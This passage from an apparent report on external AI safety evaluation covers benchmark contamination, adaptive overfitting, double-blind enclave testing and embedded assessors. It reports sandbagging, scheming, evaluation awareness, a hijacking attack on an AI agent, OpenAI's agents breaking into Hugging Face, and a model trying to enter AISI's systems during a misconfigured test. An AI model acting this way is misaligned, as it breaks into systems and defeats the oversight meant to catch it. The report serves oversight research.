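Prompts were assigned to the practice and official sets at random, so the two sets should be equally difficult. MLCommons describes them as statistically equivalent. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets therefore provides the matched check for memorisation that Young's study of guardrails lacked.

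However, the private set is much less useful against distributional contamination. A developer could train its model on the 12,000 practice prompts until it learned their style, which would also raise its score on the official prompts because they come from the same pool. MLCommons' rules discourage any technique that raises the score without a matching gain in safety, and MLCommons can ban offenders permanently. But it also offers the offline practice test as a tool for adjusting a system to the benchmark. Telling acceptable adjustment from gaming would require a test with prompts from a different source.

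The ban on unofficial results has a similar drawback. It stops a developer from advertising its best practice score, but on its face it would also stop an independent researcher from publishing a practice result that cast doubt on an official grade.

MLCommons is open about other weaknesses. Ghosh and colleagues list many ways the benchmark could fail, along with the precautions MLCommons did and didn't take. For example, they disclose that MLCommons had not searched the web for copies of its prompts. Readers can use this information to judge the test, and it hardly helps a developer pass it.

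In April 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a system for replacing prompts according to how they perform. It will identify prompts that no longer distinguish between models, retire them and commission new ones to fill any gaps in coverage. Each prompt will carry a record of who wrote it, when and why. MLCommons will publish the methods and criteria but keep the prompts private. It was still building the first parts of the system in 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

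This way of choosing prompts could make trends in scores hard to interpret. If MLCommons retires prompts because nearly every model passes them, the next version will be harder, and scores may fall even if the models haven't changed. MLCommons would need to run some older models on each new version to distinguish harder prompts from changes in the models. A prompt that every current model passes may also be worth keeping in case a later model fails it.

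MLCommons supports its approach with BenchRisk, a rating scheme that covers 57 ways a benchmark can fail. The median longevity score among 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons calls the scheme independent, but the list of possible failures published with AILuminate appears to be an early version of BenchRisk. AILuminate's designers therefore probably knew many of the criteria in advance, which makes the high score less impressive.

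MLCommons still withholds some results. It reports how open-weight models did on a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but doesn't name the models. This is a sensible way to invite criticism of an unfinished test without damaging a developer's reputation on weak evidence.

### A plan for 1,000 items

Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 prompts for a safeguard test. It assigns them at random to a public sample of 200 and four sealed sets of 200 each. Before the first round, it publishes the purpose, the design, the sample, the fixed scoring rules and a hash of each sealed set. A second organisation checks the sealed prompts for errors.

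The evaluator uses one sealed set in each round and then retires it. It publishes the results when the model is released, and later publishes the retired prompts, scoring materials and selected transcripts, leaving out anything dangerous. By the fourth round, outsiders can inspect three retired sets and judge whether to trust the evaluator's work. The evaluator then has to write 200 new prompts per round to continue.

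The main cost is precision. If a model fails half the prompts in a set of 200, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points either way.

If the evaluator used all 800 sealed prompts at once, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points, but the developer of a hosted model could log every prompt in a single round.

The number of prompts in an evaluation can change a decision. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model's true failure rate is above 20%, and the measured rate is 24%. With 200 prompts, the plausible range for the true rate is roughly 18–30%, so it could be on either side of the threshold. With 800 prompts, the range is roughly 21–27%, which is entirely above the threshold.

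Comparisons between rounds are even less precise. If one model fails 50% of the first set and its successor fails 42% of the second, the 8-point improvement could be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is nearly 10 points. The evaluator can narrow that margin by running both models on the new set. If the two models' results differ on 30% of the prompts, the margin falls to about 7.6 points. The evaluator can also compare each model's scores on the public sample and the sealed set, but with 200 prompts in each, this will reveal only large gaps.

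Small prompt sets are especially bad at detecting rare failures. If a model passes all 200 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If it passes all 800, the limit is about 0.4%. At a failure rate of 1%, a service that receives a million such requests would give 10,000 harmful responses.

Using only part of a very large test sacrifices very little precision. With 12,000 official prompts, MLCommons has a margin of error of about 0.9 points at a 50% score, and using all 24,000 would reduce it only to 0.6. For a test with 40 long tasks for AI agents, the margin is about 15 points, and splitting the tasks into four sets would double it for each set. An evaluator with so few tasks will probably have to reuse them, and they will stay useful only if it can keep them secret during each test.

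## Keeping a held-out test secret while it is being used

A secret test can leak even if the evaluator publishes none of it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send each question there, where the developer could record it. The developer also learns a little about the test from the score the evaluator reports. Better security can largely stop the questions from leaking, but it can't prevent the developer from learning from the scores, because the developer is meant to receive them.

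### Promises not to keep the questions

The makers of ARC-AGI, a test built from visual puzzles, keep two secret sets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that OpenAI's o3 took only the "semi-private" set, which is unpublished but has been processed by commercial models. The makers held back the fully private set because testing a hosted model on it might leak it, which limits its use for measuring the models people most want to test. The score for a newer model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) also comes from a semi-private set.

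Most evaluators rely on contracts and on promises not to log their questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say such safeguards have long kept outside test prompts confidential. Bucknall and colleagues are less sure. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but it is unclear whether they apply it to outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. If a developer breaks a contract, the evaluator can pursue a claim only after discovering the breach.

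A security experiment in 2026 showed how such promises can fail. HD Moore of the cybersecurity firm Dragos put unique fake secrets, such as access keys and web addresses, into nearly two million prompts and watched for anyone using them. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, data leaked from at least three AI providers, and zero-retention settings were not always honored. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that one Chinese AI laboratory's systems visited the secret addresses from about two-thirds of the prompts that Moore had sent to its models and marked for no data collection or zero retention.

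Moore's experiment mostly concerned hosting companies and resellers, so it can't show how often a large developer breaks an agreement with an evaluator. But an evaluator could borrow the method by putting a web address in a few of its questions, a different one for each developer, and running the test with network access off. A later visit to an address would show that some person or program had read the question. The evaluator would learn very little if there were no visits.

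### Why both sides want secrecy

Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines. This is easy with an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model would have to hand over its weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which a developer has given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

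Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem arises when both overlaps are non-empty:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

The evaluator may need the model's internals or a version without safeguards, and the developer wants to protect both. The developer may not need to read the test questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to check is to monitor what the evaluator sends. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for secure testing protect only the developer. Outside testing is largely voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline.

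One objection is that secrecy makes the test worse. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead tell the evaluator more about the model. The evaluator might waste time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but would stay more independent.

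A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer must give up some control and both sides must trust the same organisation. NIST began something similar in July 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a closed test environment where some participants submit datasets and others submit models. NIST scores the models and keeps the data out of training.

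| Method | Who could still read the questions | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or no-logging promise | The developer | A signed agreement | The evaluator can rarely check it |
| Evaluator's own machines | Only the evaluator | The model's weights | Developers of closed models rarely agree |
| Neutral intermediary | The intermediary | An organisation both sides trust | The developer gives up some control |
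| Secure hardware | Only the evaluator, if the system works | Special chips, legal work and code review | Software flaws, and trust in the cloud company and chip maker |

### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read what is inside.

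The chip also produces an attestation, a signed list of hashes that identifies the software loaded in the enclave. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, so the cloud company can't forge it. Anyone who has the source code can build the software, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. An evaluator can therefore check which program will handle its questions before sending any.

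Enclaves were designed to protect one customer from a cloud company, whereas a double-blind test has two customers who also need protection from each other. If both inspected all the code, the developer would expose trade secrets in its code for running the model, and the evaluator's grading code might reveal its method. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out the sensitive parts. Software then checks that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

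The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the questions and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks for an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions to practise with.
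5. Each party uploads its secret material and its code, with any sensitive parts blacked out.
6. Each reviews what it can see of the other's code, along with the check on the hidden parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they chose.

Two evaluators used this system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that MLCommons supplied from the AILuminate reserve, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that handled the uploads and approvals. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the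 prompts nor the model's responses.

AVERI's staff decrypted the responses to their prompts and graded them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilot is evidence that the procedure can be carried out, but because nobody published a safety score, the public can't use it to judge the model or to see whether contamination had affected earlier results.

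### How much the pilot protected

The partners wrote the technical report themselves, but it discloses several weaknesses. Running Gemini using only open-source components would have taken Google a great deal of engineering work, so some proprietary code remained. AVERI accepted this, knowing it could neither inspect that code nor check it against the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys.

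The pilot's most serious weakness was that Google owned the model, supplied the cloud system and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave's guarantees assume that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against the customer, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose access they were trying to block. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with someone else verifying the attestation, would make the protection considerably stronger.

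The pilot still improved on a no-logging promise. An ordinary server can store questions because of a wrong setting, and a training team might later use them without knowing where they came from. Such accidents are much less likely in an enclave that deletes its keys when it shuts down.

The model was also small by frontier standards. Google has described Flash Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family, and Flash Lite ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Larger models need several chips, or several machines with encrypted connections between them. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims support for up to eight newer chips, at up to 98% of normal speed. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took that figure from earlier work by NVIDIA and didn't report their own measurement. They found that legal agreements and code review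 were the main obstacles.

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is free of flaws. In November 2026, attackers got into two services that offer AI models on secure hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that one service had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, while the other ran vulnerable software inside the protected machine. Volunteer reviewers had noticed part of the second problem months earlier.

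The evaluator also needs to know that the model it tested is the one customers will get. Otherwise, a developer could send a cautious version into the enclave and release a more permissive one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could verify which model was tested without revealing the model's details.

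### What a score gives away

Even a perfectly secure enclave has to release a result, and a developer that can test successive versions of its model can use those results to fit the model to questions the developer has never seen.

Suppose that a test has n items and the developer gets scores for k versions. If it fixes all k versions in advance, the largest gap between a measured score and the true one grows roughly as

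√(log k / n).

If the developer chooses each version after seeing the earlier scores, the gap can grow as

√(k / n).

For 1,000 items and 100 versions, the two formulas give about 0.07 and 0.32. Both leave out constants, so the figures show how differently the two errors grow but don't predict any particular score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) established the contrast in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. If the tester reports plain averages, the number of questions it can safely answer grows only in proportion to the number of items. If it adds carefully chosen random noise to its answers, that number can in principle grow exponentially.

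An artificial example shows where the extra error comes from. A guardrail has to label 1,000 secret prompts as harmful or harmless. The developer builds 100 worthless versions, each of which uses a prompt's text to choose a label effectively at random, but always gives the same prompt the same label. Each version's true accuracy is 50%, and its score on the test has a standard error of 1.6 points. The best of the 100 will score about 54% by luck.

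The developer can raise the score further by combining the versions. It keeps every version that scored above 50%, reverses the answers of every version that scored below, and takes a majority vote of all 100 on each prompt. After the reversals, a typical version is right on about 51.3% of the test prompts, and the majority vote is right on about 60%. On new prompts, the combined guardrail would still be right half the time. The developer has gained ten points without learning anything about harm or seeing any test prompts, so secure hardware would not have prevented the gain.

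No company would build this guardrail, but engineers do something similar when they keep every change that raises the score and drop every change that lowers it. Some of the changes they keep will have raised the score only by chance.

### Reporting only clear improvements

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a remedy for machine-learning competitions. The tester chooses a step size and remembers the best score it has reported so far. If a new version beats that score by more than one step, the tester reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

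With a step of 2 points, a first version that scores 70.3% is reported as 70%. A second version scores 71.1%, which isn't enough of an improvement, so the reported score stays at 70% and the developer can't tell whether its change helped slightly, did nothing or made the model much worse. A third version scores 73.4% and is reported as 74%.

This defeats the coin-toss guardrail, which depends on small differences between scores. Suppose the tester has reported 50% and uses a step of 5 points. A version that guesses at random would have to score above 55% to change the report, which is more than three standard errors above its true accuracy of 50%. The chance that any of 100 such versions does so is below 10%.

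Blum and Hardt showed that the error in the reported best score grows at most roughly as

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The Ladder's advantage is that its error bound barely increases as developers submit more versions. For 1,000 items, again leaving out constants, the bound is about 0.23 with 100 versions and 0.25 with 10,000. The earlier adaptive formula gives 3.2 for 10,000 versions, which is larger than any possible error and so guarantees nothing.

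However, the Ladder was designed to find the best entry in a competition. If a new version of a model is less safe than the last, the evaluator repeats the old, better score. An evaluator could use the Ladder for feedback during development, but still needs the actual score to decide whether a model is safe to release, and some way to warn of a decline.

*The reusable holdout* (2015), also by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes an alternative for tests that have a practice set. The tester compares the practice score with the score on the secret test. If they roughly agree, the tester confirms the practice score, which the developer already knows. If they differ, the tester gives the secret score with some noise added. MLCommons could do this with AILuminate, whose practice and official prompts come from the same pool.

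### Does this happen in practice?

The best contrary evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and gains on the old photographs went with larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the later models should have lost more accuracy on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new photographs were slightly harder.

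This is good evidence that the worst case in the mathematics is uncommon among researchers trying to build better classifiers, but it is less reassuring about safety tests. With 100 adaptive versions, √(k/n) is about 0.04 for the usual ImageNet test, which has 50,000 photographs, and 0.71 for a safety test with 200 prompts. A poor safety score may also delay a product, and a developer can often improve the score easily by making the model refuse more requests on a particular topic.

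Safety decisions also tend to require an accurate score, whereas choosing between two classifiers mainly requires knowing which is better. For someone deciding whether a failure rate is below 5%, a drop of 11 points on new items would matter a great deal, whatever caused it and even if the models' ranking stayed the same.

### How much feedback to give

An evaluator can estimate the risk by counting the versions that a developer might end up submitting. If there are M possibilities, then with 95% confidence every one of their measured scores is within

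√(ln(40M) / 2n)

of its true value. Suppose that a developer gets feedback on four versions of a model before submitting a fifth, on a test of 1,000 items. If it hears only "pass" or "fail" each time, its choices can branch in at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 ways, and the guaranteed margin is about 6 points. If it hears the exact score each time, there are about a trillion possibilities and the margin is 12.5 points. With one version and no earlier feedback, it would be 4.3 points. These are worst-case limits, and the real error will usually be smaller.

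The calculation supports some practical rules:

- Agree on the number of scored runs before testing starts, and count every run, including those by the developer's partners. Each stage of a staged release may call for another run, so the total has to cover them all.
- Give everyday feedback on a separate practice set. As Truong and colleagues note, Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions, gives entrants public scores while they work but decides the final ranking on a hidden test.
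- Report a pass or fail, or a band at least as wide as the margin of error. A breakdown into ten hazard categories gives the developer ten scores per run, each based on fewer items, so save it for later.
- Hold back detailed results until the developer has fixed the version it will release. If engineers need examples in order to repair a fault, take them from the practice set or write new ones.
- Replace the secret items once the agreed runs are used up, or sooner if there are signs of a leak.

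An evaluator that finds a serious danger should break the rules on rounding and delay, because the developer needs the full details at once, including the prompts that exposed the problem. The evaluator should then retire those prompts, even though it will have to replace them.

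## Choosing an assurance provider and setting its terms

A body outside the developer has to enforce any limit on scored runs or delay in feedback. It also has to look for kinds of gaming that secret questions don't prevent, such as weak elicitation and unreported runs. How well it does this depends on its skill and on its contract, which sets what it can see, how long it has and what it can tell the public.

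### Who does the testing

Government institutes, such as CAISI and the UK's AISI, can draw on security expertise that companies may lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, thinks outside assessment helps most in highly specialised or classified fields, and with models near a threshold for dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. The institutes' partnerships with OpenAI were voluntary, so CAISI depended on the company's cooperation.

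Non-profits such as METR and Transluce tend to work on questions further from any product. Apollo Research argues for such specialists using the example of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A developer knows its own training runs far better than any outsider, but detecting scheming takes different skills from building models and doesn't set one product apart from another. An outside group can therefore pool this expertise and use it at several developers. Apollo concedes that this works only if outside review becomes normal practice.

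Commercial testers can cover many models quickly. Gray Swan, for example, writes its own tests and runs each new release on them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, and many of the attacks come from public competitions.

Professional auditors, such as accounting and certification firms, are better suited to checking records than to judging whether a test brings out a model's full ability. An auditor could compare the developer's computing logs with its system card and ask about any run missing from the card. Selective reporting is hard to detect otherwise, so a developer might reasonably hire both an auditor to count the runs and a specialist to judge the tests.

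### Three levels of access to the model

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside testing into three levels. Each level adds to the one before. (A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from partway through training.)

| Level | What the tester can do | What the tester may find |
|---|---|---|
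| 1, black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs and chain of thought; test checkpoints and helpful-only versions; switch safety filters on and off | Obvious dangerous capabilities, and refusals that hide an ability |
| 2, grey-box | Fine-tune the model on the tester's own data; see the probability of each token; see how the filters respond | Abilities that prompting misses, and weaknesses in the safeguards |
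| 3, white-box | Read and alter the model's internal activity; choose the objective for further training; examine the filters directly | Backdoors and hidden behaviour that may never appear in ordinary outputs |

The difference between the first two levels is easiest to see with a rare answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it gives a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens:

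P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m,

where each p is the probability of that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose that a harmful answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.1. The model will give it once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, although a service that received a million such requests would produce it about 100 times. A grey-box tester can read off the four probabilities and multiply them. This works only for an exact wording the tester has thought of, and a model can usually express the same thing in many ways.

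Each level of access also helps against a different form of gaming. Helpful-only versions prevent a developer from getting a low capability score through refusals. Training on a correct demonstration recovered the hidden abilities in the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, and evaluators need the fine-tuning access of level 2 to do this. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access to address evaluation awareness, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless in everything it writes.

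In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They considered level 2 clearly feasible for today's companies. The main objection to deeper access is that it can expose trade secrets. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and more detailed internal data might help someone reconstruct its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators run only approved operations.

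However, all three levels describe only what the developer shows the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues treat what the evaluator shows the developer as the other half of the problem. An evaluator could have white-box access and still give the developer every test question on the first day.

### How long testers get

Anthropic gave Apollo and AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had offered more than that minimum. They list at least 20 business days even for level 1, which they consider the lowest level the code allows, so the time given to Sonnet 4.5's outside testers was too short even for that level.

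A short deadline also makes gaming easier. Testers with one to three weeks usually can't design new evaluations or rerun failed ones, so they rely on existing tools and public benchmarks. Those are the tests that a developer or its model is most likely to have seen. During longer testing, though, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version in the report may differ from the one it releases.

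Giving assessors extra information is of little use if they don't have time to read it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at first and six in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having significantly worse judgement than a human researcher. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

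### What testers need to know besides the model

Charnock and colleagues divide the information a developer could share into four groups: training data, the set-up in which the model will run, internal evaluations, and safeguards. A developer sharing the minimum about its internal evaluations only makes assertions about the results. OpenAI, for example, once confirmed to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict its own. A developer sharing the most gives the evaluator full internal reports and transcripts, which could show whether a low score came from a weak attempt and whether the developer dropped an inconvenient result.

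If a model always allows people to shut it down in a published test of shutdown resistance, prompting cannot establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies such behaviour, argues that only training data and logs can, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Developers are reluctant to share these records, but an evaluator that wants to detect gaming should probably ask for them before it asks for white-box access.

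### The case for embedded assessors

Apollo and others argue that outside testing just before a launch comes too late. By then the developer has finished most of the training, so an evaluator can't watch unwanted behaviour emerge. The developer's staff may also have been using the model for months. An evaluator who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell whether the developer removed a problem or trained the model not to show it.

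OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that outside groups have tested early checkpoints of its models since GPT-4. It also told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), that outside testers received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the version intended for launch. But a few checkpoints don't show what the training rewarded or how the company used the model internally. An embedded assessor could investigate both.

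In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match the pledge. OpenAI had already hosted a smaller trial between 21 July and 11 August that year, in which METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, each sent one researcher to study its internal monitoring system.

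On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The payment terms below come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will assess | Access | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and logs | Yes |
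| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and whether OpenAI's monitors catch it | Checkpoints, records of the run and monitoring records; the monitor study is agreed only in outline | No |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate; in 2027, how their results affect release decisions | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No |
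| Goodfire | What a model's internal activity reveals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Yes |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding good results. The model can learn to cheat if the reward is badly designed, so the records of a reinforcement learning run are valuable evidence.

Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will examine: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, so it has more freedom to find something nobody expected.

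Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the model, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. This work is useful, but if OpenAI trained a model until Goodfire's tools no longer detected a problem, a clean result from the same tools would be weak evidence that the problem had gone. A different assessor with different methods would have to check.

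### Who controls the report

An embedded assessor learns things the public can't check, so its terms of publication are as important as its access. In the summer trial, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose any redactions. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how much is missing.

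METR accepted different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating developers shared their most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers had to approve any non-public facts in the public report.

Apollo obtained better terms in November. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

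Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, which here means a statement confirming the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an engineer mentioned a test run that the system card left out, Apollo could look for the run in the logs it has or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If neither worked, the public would learn that OpenAI had declined an attestation but perhaps not what it concerned.

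OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will have access to full reports and can speak with the assessors directly. This gives an unredacted account to people with authority, but not to anyone outside the organisation.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the November agreements fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an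 NPR report.

OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's wording an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

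OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and can follow a set process to get official statements about what they learn informally. Its announcement describes access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its argument that this will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

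The critics are right that Altman's commitment hasn't been fulfilled. An employee doesn't normally need approval to talk to a colleague. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than its October proposal, which called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, goes further and questions whether the assessments are independent at all. Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the studies valuable, but agrees that they don't fulfil the commitment.

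The limits hamper some investigations more than others. Apollo may well be able to determine whether one training run rewarded deception by examining its data, rewards and logs. Finding a problem that nobody thought to list is much harder when OpenAI has agreed the models, periods and questions in advance. The limits can also hide gaming. If a developer ran a test five times and four of the runs fell outside the agreed period, an assessor could do its job perfectly and never learn about those four.

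Embedding assessors with a developer can also make a secret test less secure. In the summer trial, the researchers worked under escort on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. Companies worry that evaluators could carry information to rivals, and these rules protected OpenAI's secrets. But an evaluator that loaded a held-out test onto such a device would be storing it on the developer's own hardware. It is therefore better to have embedded assessors inspect the developer's records and a separate team run any secret test on hardware the developer can't read.

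### Money, ownership and early sight of the answers

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, shows how a funding agreement can undermine a carefully designed test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the test. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the partnership.

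Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But OpenAI, which had the record score, had also seen the answers, and readers could not take that into account when the score came out. Prompt disclosure, along with a score on the held-back problems alone, would have answered most of the criticism.

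Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest, since a tester that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to publish bad news. METR avoids this conflict by refusing compensation, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it still accepts access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer could punish an unwelcome report by not inviting METR back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, partly because no uniform rules protect evaluators. METR has also tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, so an evaluator may not need an invitation if it can download the weights.

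Ownership can also matter. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A contract could require the assessor to disclose any talks about such a sale.

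### When the test itself causes harm

In a test of hacking ability, a model is given tools and targets, and one wrong setting can connect it to someone's real systems. In 2026, ITPro traced incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" at one testing firm, Irregular. OpenAI listed the firm, under its former name Pattern Labs, among the outside testers for o3.

These incidents complicate Apollo's case for pooling expertise. A specialist that works for several developers learns more than any of them could alone, but its mistakes also spread to all of them. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that evaluators could inadvertently carry one company's knowledge to another.

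An outside tester's set-up needs checking even if the tester has a good reputation. Government testers also make mistakes. AISI misconfigured a task, and a model working on it tried to enter AISI's evaluation systems. The contract should require someone who didn't build the environment to test its isolation before the model starts. It should also specify who watches the network during the run, who can stop the run, and how quickly the tester must tell the developer and any outside victim about a breach.

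### What the law and voluntary agreements require

The EU's code of practice has the most detailed rules on who tests models and under what conditions. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. They must give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely.

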